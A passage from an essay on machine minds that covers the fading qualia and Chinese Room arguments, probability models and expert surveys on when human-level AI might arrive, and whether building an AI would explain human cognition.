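2. Surgeons could turn you into that copy by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour would never change.
3. Somewhere along the way, your experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature works so abruptly.
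5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which you watched a basketball game and saw the players' bright red uniforms as a faint pink. You would still insist, and believe, that they were bright red. You would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy probably has experiences like yours.

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. Seth's main objection is that the chips may be impossible to make. If a neuron's behaviour depends on its metabolism and on chemicals spreading through the tissue, silicon parts would behave a little differently, and eventually the person would too. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if Seth is right, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have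 the right organisation.

The step about fading has its own problem, because someone whose brain is half silicon says exactly the same things about their experience as the finished copy does. If you don't trust the copy's reports, it is unclear why you should trust that person's. Chalmers relies on the fact that rational, conscious beings are usually right about their own experience, but all known examples of such beings have ordinary brains.

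His argument is still a serious challenge to the view that a perfect functional copy of a brain could lack conscious experience. It does not apply to language models, because their parts interact very differently from those of a brain.

### Could a lack of understanding limit performance?

Searle's argument sets no limit on what machines can do, because he assumes that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. This is why Chalmers defines AI by its behaviour when he asks whether it will exist within centuries.

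The argument would limit what computers can do only if some work requires real understanding or experience. Seth thinks consciousness might be necessary for some forms of intelligence, and that some abilities might depend on features of living tissue that no computer can simulate well enough. Both are possible, but he does not name a job that computers could not do, and he accepts that a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may itself be intelligent.

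The computer scientist Mark Bishop argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021) that computers "cannot understand anything at all". He draws on the Chinese Room and the Lucas–Penrose argument, and he uses this lack of understanding to explain crashes by self-driving cars, racist chatbots and the failure to build machines that can carry knowledge from one domain to another. His explanation is more general than that of critics such as Judea Pearl, who blame AI's mistakes on systems that learn correlations without grasping causes.

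The Chinese Room cannot support Bishop's explanation that programs fail because they understand nothing, since the room answers perfectly while supposedly understanding nothing. A total lack of understanding also cannot explain why one program fails at a task and a later one succeeds, because on Bishop's view neither program understands anything.

Bishop makes a more specific claim that people can test. He argues that because neural networks represent things as points in a mathematical space, they are best suited to numerical data in which distances mean something. He asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" could be. There may not be one, but language models learn useful positions for such words from how people use them, and they answer questions about bananas and doors quite well. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also count against the idea that machines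 cannot apply what they have learned to something new. Bishop could still predict that machines without understanding will always do worse than people at some kind of work, but he would have to specify which kind.

### What such a machine could teach

The argument matters more for what AI could reveal about the mind than for whether human-level AI can be built. Searle imagines that people also pass him stories and questions in English. His English answers are no better than his Chinese ones, but he understands only the English. You could not discover what accounts for this difference by studying the quality of the answers.

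A human-level machine might leave scientists in a similar position. If it had no experiences, it would show one way to do people's work without explaining why people feel anything while they do it. One theory identifies consciousness with a global workspace, a system that shares information widely. Even a language model with such a workspace would not settle the matter for Seth, who doubts that any computation is enough. The problem is less severe for understanding, because much of what people mean by it is the ability to draw inferences, answer follow-up questions and notice mistakes. A machine that did these things could show how they are possible, even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

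However, a model can help explain a property without having it. Meteorologists use computer models to work out why it rains, even though the models produce no rain. Searle accepts this use of computers, which he calls weak AI. If experience depends on metabolism, researchers could simulate neurons along with their metabolism and study how the two interact, whether or not the simulation felt anything. But they would have to include the biology on purpose, and a company that only wants a machine to do people's work has no reason to do that.

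## How probable human-level AI is over a century or more

Nobody has proved that human-level AI is impossible, but one of the arguments against it could still be right, or someone may think of a better one. Human-level AI might also be feasible and still take a thousand years. A simple model allows for both possibilities with three numbers:

- $q$ is the probability that human-level AI is infeasible.
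- $h$ is the probability that people build it in any one year, if it is feasible and they have not built it already.
- $T$ is the number of years.

If human-level AI is feasible, the probability that people fail every year for $T$ years is $(1-h)^T$. The overall probability that they succeed within that time is therefore

$$P = (1-q)\left(1-(1-h)^T\right).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 15% and $h$ is 1%. Over 100 years, $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37, so $P$ is 0.85 × 0.63, or about 54%. Over 300 years, $P$ is about 81%. The table shows $P$ for other values.

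| q | h | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% | 22% | 50% |
| 15% | 1% | 54% | 81% |
| 15% | 3% | 81% | 85% |
| 50% | 1% | 32% | 48% |
| 50% | 3% | 48% | 50% |

Tripling $h$ from 1% to 3% raises $P$ by 27 percentage points over 100 years but by only 4 over 300. Raising $q$ from 15% to 50% lowers $P$ by 33 points over 300 years. As $T$ grows, $P$ approaches $1-q$ for any $h$ above zero. So unless progress is extremely slow, a forecast for several centuries depends mostly on how seriously you take the impossibility arguments and very little on how fast AI is improving this year.

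Long failure would also be evidence that human-level AI is infeasible. By Bayes' rule, if $q$ is 15% today and $h$ is 1%, then after $T$ years without success $q$ should rise to

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-h)^T},$$

which is about 33% after 100 years and 78% after 300.

### Laplace's rule

The model needs a value for $h$, which nobody knows. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for this kind of ignorance. Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last $N$ days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any sunrises were observed. The probability that the sun rises tomorrow is then $(N+1)/(N+2)$, which is 80% after three sunrises.

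For AI, each year without success is a failed trial. After $n$ failures, the probability of failing $m$ more times is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\dots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. The probability of another 100 years of failure is therefore 71/171, which leaves about a 58% chance of success. For 300 years, the chance of success is about 81%.

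These figures assume that human-level AI is feasible. If there is a 15% chance that it isn't, they fall to 50% and 69%.

The estimate depends heavily on the start date. Counting from 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, gives 226 failures and lowers the chance of success in the next century to 31%. Counting from 2000, when Davidson thinks computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises it to 79%.

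Counting in months instead of years barely changes the forecast, because it multiplies past and future trials by the same number. Counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial can change it a lot, because the number of researchers is growing. If the next century contains ten times as many researcher-years as the past 70 years did, Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of success. Counting this way raised Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 20% to 71%.

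### Davidson's correction

Laplace's rule gives far too high a probability of early success. It implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building human-level AI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would have started with a much lower probability.

Davidson therefore chooses the probability of success in the first year using evidence from other technologies. If that probability is $1/N$, and you otherwise keep Laplace's method, the chance of $m$ more failures after $n$ failures becomes

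$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2. With 70 failures so far, the chances of success are:

| First-year probability | Next 100 years | Next 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 58% | 81% |
| 1/100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1/300 | 21% | 45% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 22% |

Davidson favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. One of his comparisons is with 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years. Another is with inventions that transformed work as much as AGI would, which he thinks arrive less than once a century. He considers all of these comparisons fairly weak. The start date matters much less at 1/300, where moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the 100-year figure only from 21% to 24%.

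His final estimate is a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with low and high estimates of 5% and 35%. It averages several versions of the model, some of which count researcher-years or growth in computing power instead of calendar years, and it includes an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post that explains Davidson's model, calls the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson admits that research is not really a series of independent attempts. But he tried another model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades its estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

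A bigger weakness is that Davidson deliberately left out of the model how capable AI systems are. He asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and whether AGI existed yet. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today the omitted evidence points the other way. AI agents can finish some software tasks that take a person a week, which is good reason to put the probability of AGI by 2100 well above 20%.

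### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect later developments. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

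Over centuries, the year by which the forecast probability reaches 90% is more relevant, but it is much less stable. The group's wiki, AI Impacts, gives 2288 for the 2022 survey and 2186 for 2023. The date probably moved a century closer because few researchers have a firm opinion about the 23rd century, and small changes in their answers about the next few decades have a large effect on the far end of the curve, rather than because of anything they learned in one year.

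*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey's standard was lower, since machines only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, which includes computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry and answers new questions every month. In 2026 the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This is high, given how demanding the institute's definition of AGI is. If the panellists do agree by 2100, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by that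 year. In the simple model, a $q$ of 10% and an $h$ of 3% would give about the same figure for 2100.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. In the latest survey, the 50% date for this was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, the dates were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks, a gap of 69 years.

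The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations makes little sense, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The survey does not fully explain the gap. Perhaps respondents think of short exercises when they read "task" and of everything a nurse does in a day when they read "occupation".

Respondents can also overlook differences that should matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when AI would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, which is an easier standard than every task. The 50% date was 2059 or 2060, about the same as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022 when it asked about every task.

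A single median year therefore sounds much more precise than it is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead. It combines the answers to both questions and puts the chance that full automation is feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may also be biased towards optimism, because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it.

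### How many say "never"?

Very few AI researchers say that human-level AI will never exist. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9% (four people) thought AGI could not be achieved and 22.3% thought it already existed. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 2% of those polled said "never" and 37% expected it within ten years, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). That sample was hardly neutral, because two companies trying to build AGI ran the poll, and people who think the goal is impossible have little reason to attend such a conference.

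The share who say "never" is not an estimate of $q$, because someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is infeasible would still give a date if asked for a best guess. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only about 4% of respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, but about one in six said it would never reach 90%. This second group saw more than a 10% chance that it would never arrive.

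AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Each curve eventually reaches 100%, so this method hides doubts about whether human-level AI will ever be built.

Researchers disagree much more about methods. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% were confident that current methods were enough. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought making existing systems bigger was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These doubts are a reason to lower $h$ for the next decade or so, but they affect $q$ much less, because a century leaves time for several breakthroughs.

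### From 2029 to 2200

For a 2018 book, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. According to the book's publisher, Packt, five declined to guess. The other 18 gave years ranging from 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, from Rodney Brooks. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099.

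Brooks had been at least as pessimistic a year earlier in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), predicting "well over 100 years" and perhaps many hundreds. But the magazine had asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, and Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people. Human-level AI need not be conscious, so he may have answered a harder question.

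Brooks also publishes dated predictions and grades them every year. In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that his predictions have held up well and were slightly too optimistic, though he did not foresee that large language models would be the next big thing.

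He deserves credit for tracking the accuracy of his predictions, and he has been right about how slowly robots and self-driving cars reach the public. But many of his predictions say "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct however late the technology arrives. They are also mostly about machines that move around in the physical world, so their accuracy is weak evidence that machines won't match humans at cognitive work until 2200.

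The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that human-level AI would take about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if not. He based the longer estimate on asking AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human level in the past 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that they typically said less than 10% of the way, and only one had seen progress speed up. At a constant rate of 5% to 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

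This method has the advantage of asking people about work they know well. However, the sample was small and informal, and the same arithmetic applied to a similar question in a larger survey gave 36 years instead of 372. The method also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, and the recent progress of OpenAI's agents on research tasks suggests that the speed has changed a great deal since Hanson asked.

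In 2010, Chalmers guessed, without relying on a model or survey, that human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100. He distrusted forecasts that only extrapolated the speed of computers, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Even so, he argued in his later reply to critics that a large gap between current and human-level AI is a reason to doubt that it will arrive within years or perhaps decades, but not to doubt that it will arrive within centuries.

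### Forecasts that failed

Optimistic predictions of human-level AI have often been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000. Hans Moravec thought in 1976 that ten years might be enough and later changed his estimate to 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted runaway machine intelligence by 2021, though he no longer endorsed this by the time Chalmers cited it.

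Open Philanthropy describes a 1973 survey of British and American computer scientists in which almost all correctly expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years.

Sceptics have made large mistakes too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. Landgrebe and Smith claimed in 2019 that machines could never hold a convincing conversation, but machines were doing so within a few years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now says that AI researchers had expected human-level AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might take just a few years (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

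In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls that impressive demonstrations in 1983 wrongly persuaded him that AI was close, so he left graduate school to work on it for nine years. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and he expects AGI no earlier than about 2150. That record is a good reason to distrust excitement over a demonstration, but a weaker reason to dismiss systems that people already use for a large amount of paid work.

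Comparing the two records is unfair to the optimists because most of the long forecasts have not yet been tested. A forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 1985 had failed by the end of that year, but a forecast of 2200 can be proved wrong in our lifetimes only if human-level AI arrives early.

The past failures rule out a high constant $h$. If the chance of success had been 10% every year since 1956, the probability of 70 failures in a row would be about 0.06%. But with a 1% chance it would be 49%, and with a 0.1% chance 93%, so the failures are weak evidence for choosing between those two rates. The chance also probably wasn't constant. Simon's generation had computers far too weak to run today's neural networks, so their failures are very weak evidence about the chance of success now.

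### Defeaters

The figures so far mostly assume that people keep trying. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Chalmers divides the obstacles that could stop people ("defeaters") into situational ones, such as a catastrophe or a lack of resources, and motivational ones, such as losing interest or deciding not to build the machine.

A permanent defeater fits easily into the model. Let $d$ be the yearly probability that something ends AI research for good. Each year then brings success, a defeater or neither, and the formula becomes

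$$P=(1-q)\,\frac{h}{h+d}\left(1-(1-h-d)^T\right).$$

Assume a 15% chance that human-level AI is impossible ($q$) and, if it is possible, a 1% chance each year of building it ($h$). The chance of building it within 300 years is then 81%. This falls to 74% if there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a defeater ($d$), an event that permanently ends the attempt, and to 56% if $d$ is 0.5%. Defeaters matter more when progress is slow, because they have more time to happen first. If $h$ and $d$ are both 0.1%, the chance that human-level AI comes first is at most 50%, however long people try.

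A temporary interruption matters much less over centuries. With the same $q$ and $h$, a ten-year worldwide pause that starts now lowers the probability over 100 years from 54% to 51%, and the probability over 300 years by less than half a percentage point. A 50-year pause lowers the 100-year probability to 34%, but the 300-year probability only falls from 81% to 78%. The calculation counts only the lost time, but a pause could also change what people do afterwards, for instance by giving them time to agree on a permanent ban.

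Over a century or more, a collapse of civilization would therefore prevent human-level AI only if it were very deep or very long. A war that destroyed every chip factory might delay AI by decades, but the survivors would still have books and know that computers and neural networks work. Human extinction would prevent it permanently, and so might a collapse after which people could never rebuild an industrial economy, for example because they had used up the most accessible fuels and metals.

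AI itself might cause a catastrophe. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Such a disaster would prevent human-level AI only if it happened before that AI was built, and many of the scenarios that worry people involve systems already at or above human level.

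A more ordinary possibility is that people lose interest. People walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has in the more than 50 years since. The trips were very expensive and earned almost nothing. Funding for AI also collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, but it recovered both times, and AI now earns money long before it reaches human level. Interest might still fade near the end. If machines did 95% of cognitive work cheaply, companies might not think the remaining 5% was worth the cost of automating. But human-level AI would remain unbuilt for centuries only if everyone who could afford to finish it stayed uninterested, including governments and curious academics.

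Nearly 40% of researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but 70% of those in the earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. A slowdown is also much less than a ban that lasts for centuries. Such a ban would have to cover every country capable of the research, and it would become harder to enforce if computing power kept getting cheaper. If the ban had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years.

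## Whether making a mind explains it

Many scientists have hoped that building human-level AI would also explain how human minds work, and this hope is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think by running a small-scale model of the world in their heads, much as engineers of his time used machines to predict the tides. A few years later Grey Walter, one of the cyberneticists, who studied control and communication in both animals and machines, built robot "tortoises" with two artificial nerve cells each. The tortoises steered towards lights and around obstacles, and Walter took them to show that complicated behaviour can come from very few parts.

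The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1983 that AI had two goals. One was to make computers do smart things so that people don't have to. The other was to simulate people on computers and so "find out how humans work". Van Rooij and colleagues, who quote him, think the field has largely forgotten the second goal.

People who connect the two goals often cite a line that the physicist Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard near the end of his life: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* interprets this to mean that you understand a thing when you can take it apart, rebuild it and know where it would break. He may have meant something narrower, because he also wrote on the board that one should know how to solve every problem that has been solved. That sounds like advice to work out results in physics for yourself.

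Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," does not show that building a mind would explain it, though people use it that way. It implies that you can create anything you understand, not that you understand anything you create. People can have a child, for example, without understanding embryology.

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a better reason to build things, which is that inventing a mechanism that produces some behaviour is much easier than working out the mechanism from the behaviour. He imagined a cart with two light sensors, each connected to the motor of one wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the cart swerves away. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. An observer who didn't know about the wires might call the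 first cart timid and the second aggressive, and assume a far more complicated mechanism than two wires.

### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues coined the word "makeism" for the view that if cognition is a form of computation, then some or all of the following are true:

- (a) People can build cognition in a computer.
- (b) If they build it, they can explain it.
- (c) They cannot explain it without building it.

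As van Rooij and colleagues use the term, every makeist accepts (b), but only some accept (c). Van Rooij and colleagues reject (a) because of the Ingenia Theorem, which does not show what they think it does. But even if (a) is true, (b) and (c) could be false. These two claims also need separate tests, because building a mind might be enough to explain it without being necessary, or necessary without being enough.

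### Can people explain a mind without building one?

Taken literally, (c) is very hard to defend as a general rule about explanation. Astronomers can explain why the Sun shines, how long it will last and why other stars have different colours, even though they cannot build a star.

Defenders of (c) usually have simulation in mind. Granger (2017), in *How Brains Are Built*, holds that when we fully understand something, we can specify its causes and effects completely enough to simulate it. Astronomers simulate stars, so the example doesn't refute this version. The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas add a practical reason. Nobody can work out in their head what thousands of interacting parts will do, so researchers have to run the model to learn what their theory predicts.

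That is a good argument for running models, but some discoveries about the mind need only pencil and paper. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent combination of beliefs. With 60 beliefs to accept or reject, there are 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>18</sup>. A mind that checked a thousand every second would need more than 30 million years. Mathematicians have shown that this problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best combination. The psychologist can therefore tell, without building anything, that the theory needs changing. Perhaps people settle for a combination that is coherent enough, or perhaps their beliefs have a simple structure that makes the search easier. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend this kind of work as "theory without makeing".

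Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij make another argument against (c) in *Modern Alchemy* (2025). If explaining the mind requires building one, and building one is intractable, then nobody will ever explain the mind, which they treat as a reason to reject (c). But that conclusion could be true even if it is unwelcome, and the argument also relies on the Ingenia Theorem. The star and the pencil-and-paper proof are stronger reasons to reject (c).

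### What a working program shows

The case for (b) starts with the fact that a program has to be complete to run. A psychologist can write that people "use context" to understand a question without explaining further, but a programmer has to specify what the context is and what to do with it.

In the 1970s Wendy Lehnert, who worked on programs that answer questions, argued that experiments alone could not explain how people answer even a simple question like "What's your name?". She proposed writing a program based on a theory of how they do it and looking at where it failed. Suppose such a program answers "Do you know what time it is?" with "Yes". The answer is correct, but the asker wanted to know the time, so the theory must have left out how people recognise a request. Such failures can reveal gaps no one had noticed.

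A working program proves that the theory behind it is sufficient, meaning that a system of this kind can produce the behaviour. This matters most when people have claimed that no such system could. Walter's robot tortoises, for example, showed that finding a light while avoiding obstacles does not take a large brain.

Researchers can also do experiments on a program that they could never do on a person. They can save its exact state, remove one part, and run it again on the same input. They can also train the same network from scratch twice, once with questions in its data and once without.

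However, a program explains something only if its parts do what their names suggest. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his suggestion that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a similar test in Read the Sequences' *Dreams of AI Design*. He would ask AI designers to explain what their system does, and why, without pointing to humans as an example. The designer of a game-playing program could say that it searches several moves ahead and picks the move that leaves its opponent the worst options, but not that it thinks about its moves as we do.

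### Marr's levels

Even a program that passes these tests may work differently from a person. The neuroscientist David Marr separated the questions that researchers can ask about such a system into three levels, which he set out in a book published in 1982:

- The computational level is what problem the system solves, and why.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses to solve the problem.
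- The implementation level is how physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, carry out the procedure.

Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the levels with sorting. Suppose you have to put cards numbered 4, 2, 3 and 1 in order. One method is to find the lowest card, move it to the front, and repeat with the rest, which gives 1, 4, 2, 3 after the first move. Another is to take each card in turn and insert it in the right place among the cards before it, which gives 2, 4, 3, 1 after the first move. Both methods end with 1, 2, 3, 4, so they solve the same problem at the computational level, but they are different algorithms. A person, a laptop or a system of water pipes could carry out either one.

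Multiple realisability is the fact that many algorithms and many physical systems can produce the same capacity. If any of 20 algorithms could perform a task on any of three kinds of hardware, there are 60 possible explanations of how something performs it, and the result is consistent with all of them. So a machine that matched everything people can do would give an answer at the computational level, but would leave the algorithmic and physical levels open.

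The problem is serious but not hopeless, because algorithms that produce the same output can take different amounts of time. If you have 1,000 cards that are already in order, the first method still makes 499,500 comparisons, while the second makes only 999, so you could tell them apart with a stopwatch. Psychologists have long used timing in this way. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 thousandths of a second to their answers, which suggested that they checked the digits one at a time. The response times ruled out many explanations, but at least one alternative remained. Other researchers later showed that checking all the digits at once could produce the same pattern, if each check slowed down when there were more of them.

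### When a match is good evidence

Neuroscientists now often compare activity in an artificial network with activity in the brain, which should reveal more than comparing behaviour alone. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that researchers infer far too much from these comparisons. They think the field relies on the rule that a model does what humans do if its results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity.

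This rule has clear counterexamples. Some networks label ordinary photographs much as people do, but mislabel a panda as a gibbon after someone alters the picture in ways no person would notice. Guest and Martin point out that researchers usually respond by adjusting the network and keeping the rule.

They are right that a match proves nothing by itself, because a sundial and a quartz watch agree all afternoon. But scientists in every field treat successful predictions as evidence without treating them as proof. How strong the evidence is depends on whether a model that worked differently would have matched too:

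$$\frac{\text{odds after the match}}{\text{odds before}}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{works the same way})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{works differently})}.$$

Suppose a model that works as people do would match them on a test 95% of the time. If models that work differently would match 90% of the time, a match raises the odds that a model works as people do by a factor of only 1.06. If they would match 5% of the time, it raises those odds 19-fold. Comparisons are therefore most informative when researchers choose tests on which different mechanisms should give different results, such as tests that look for unusual errors or use altered images.

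### Systems that nobody designed in detail

Lehnert's argument assumed that programmers understand the program because they wrote it. This was mostly true of symbolic AI, but not of trained neural networks. Training explains how a network came to have an ability, but not how the finished network answers a question. Similarly, evolution explains how people came to have brains, but not how brains work.

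People have often made things before they understood them. The alchemist Johann Böttger produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, many decades before modern chemistry could explain what happens to clay in a kiln, so (b) fails for porcelain. It also fails for today's neural networks, at least when their training ends. Researchers can then study the finished network, with far better access than they have to a brain, but the explanation comes from studying the network and not from having built it.

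The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives another reason to expect AI's success to teach us little about the mind. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten programs with researchers' own knowledge built in. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how strong players think, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on searching about 200 million positions a second. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

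If Sutton is right, engineers could reach human-level AI while learning very little about human minds. AI and cognitive science do seem to have moved apart. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo says that during AI's rapid growth over the last ten years, the field has "not quite succeeded" in staying close to cognitive science.

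But the bitter lesson is mainly about what engineers need to build into a system, and psychologists may still learn from the abilities the system develops. If a simple learning rule and a lot of experience are enough to produce an ability, that is evidence against theories that say the ability requires special built-in knowledge. Learning and search may also be a large part of how brains work, in which case Sutton's general methods are a theory of the mind, though a very incomplete one.

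### Neuroscience on a microchip

Could researchers understand a mind if they had a perfect copy to examine freely? In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a simple version of this question by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502. Engineers completely understand this processor, which was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped how all 3,510 transistors were connected, much as anatomists map a brain. They used the map to write a simulator that could run old video games and show the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

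They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for just one game. These transistors only do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and one game needed a job that the others did not. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in an animal might wrongly conclude that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind* recalls a similar warning from the neuroscientist Charles Gross, who told his students to imagine pulling a tube out of a radio, hearing the radio whine, and naming the tube "the whine center".

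An automatic analysis of the wiring did little better. It sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also examined what made individual transistors switch on and how their activity was related, and they analyzed recordings of the whole chip. They found plenty of patterns, many of them similar to patterns in brains. But they did not find the basic cycle that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one.

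The test was harsh in some ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum instead of running a whole game. They also accept that the parts of a large brain are far more specialised than those of the chip, so methods that look for specialised parts may work better on brains. In other ways the test was generous, since the chip is tiny and predictable and they had complete data. The result is strong evidence that having a faithful copy of a system is not enough to explain it, although they could do all these experiments only because they had the copy.

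### Porcelain and mainframes

Many cognitive scientists describe their work as reverse engineering the mind. Reverse engineering means analysing an existing object to work out how it was made or how it works. Guest and colleagues argue in *Modern Alchemy* that the term covers two incompatible activities.

One is copying a substance, as Europeans did when they tried to make Chinese porcelain. They wanted a material with the same properties, such as whiteness, hardness and translucency. The more of these a sample shared with the original, the more confident they could be that they had succeeded. It took them centuries, and they had help from a Jesuit missionary in China who sent home details of the process.

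The other is copying a computer. IBM's System/360 went on the market in 1965, and by 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies had a working clone. They wanted to run IBM's software, so the clone had to produce the same outputs from the same programs, but its internal parts could be completely different. One model combined features that no single IBM machine had. Whether the clone worked depended on whether it ran the software correctly, regardless of how closely its circuits resembled IBM's.

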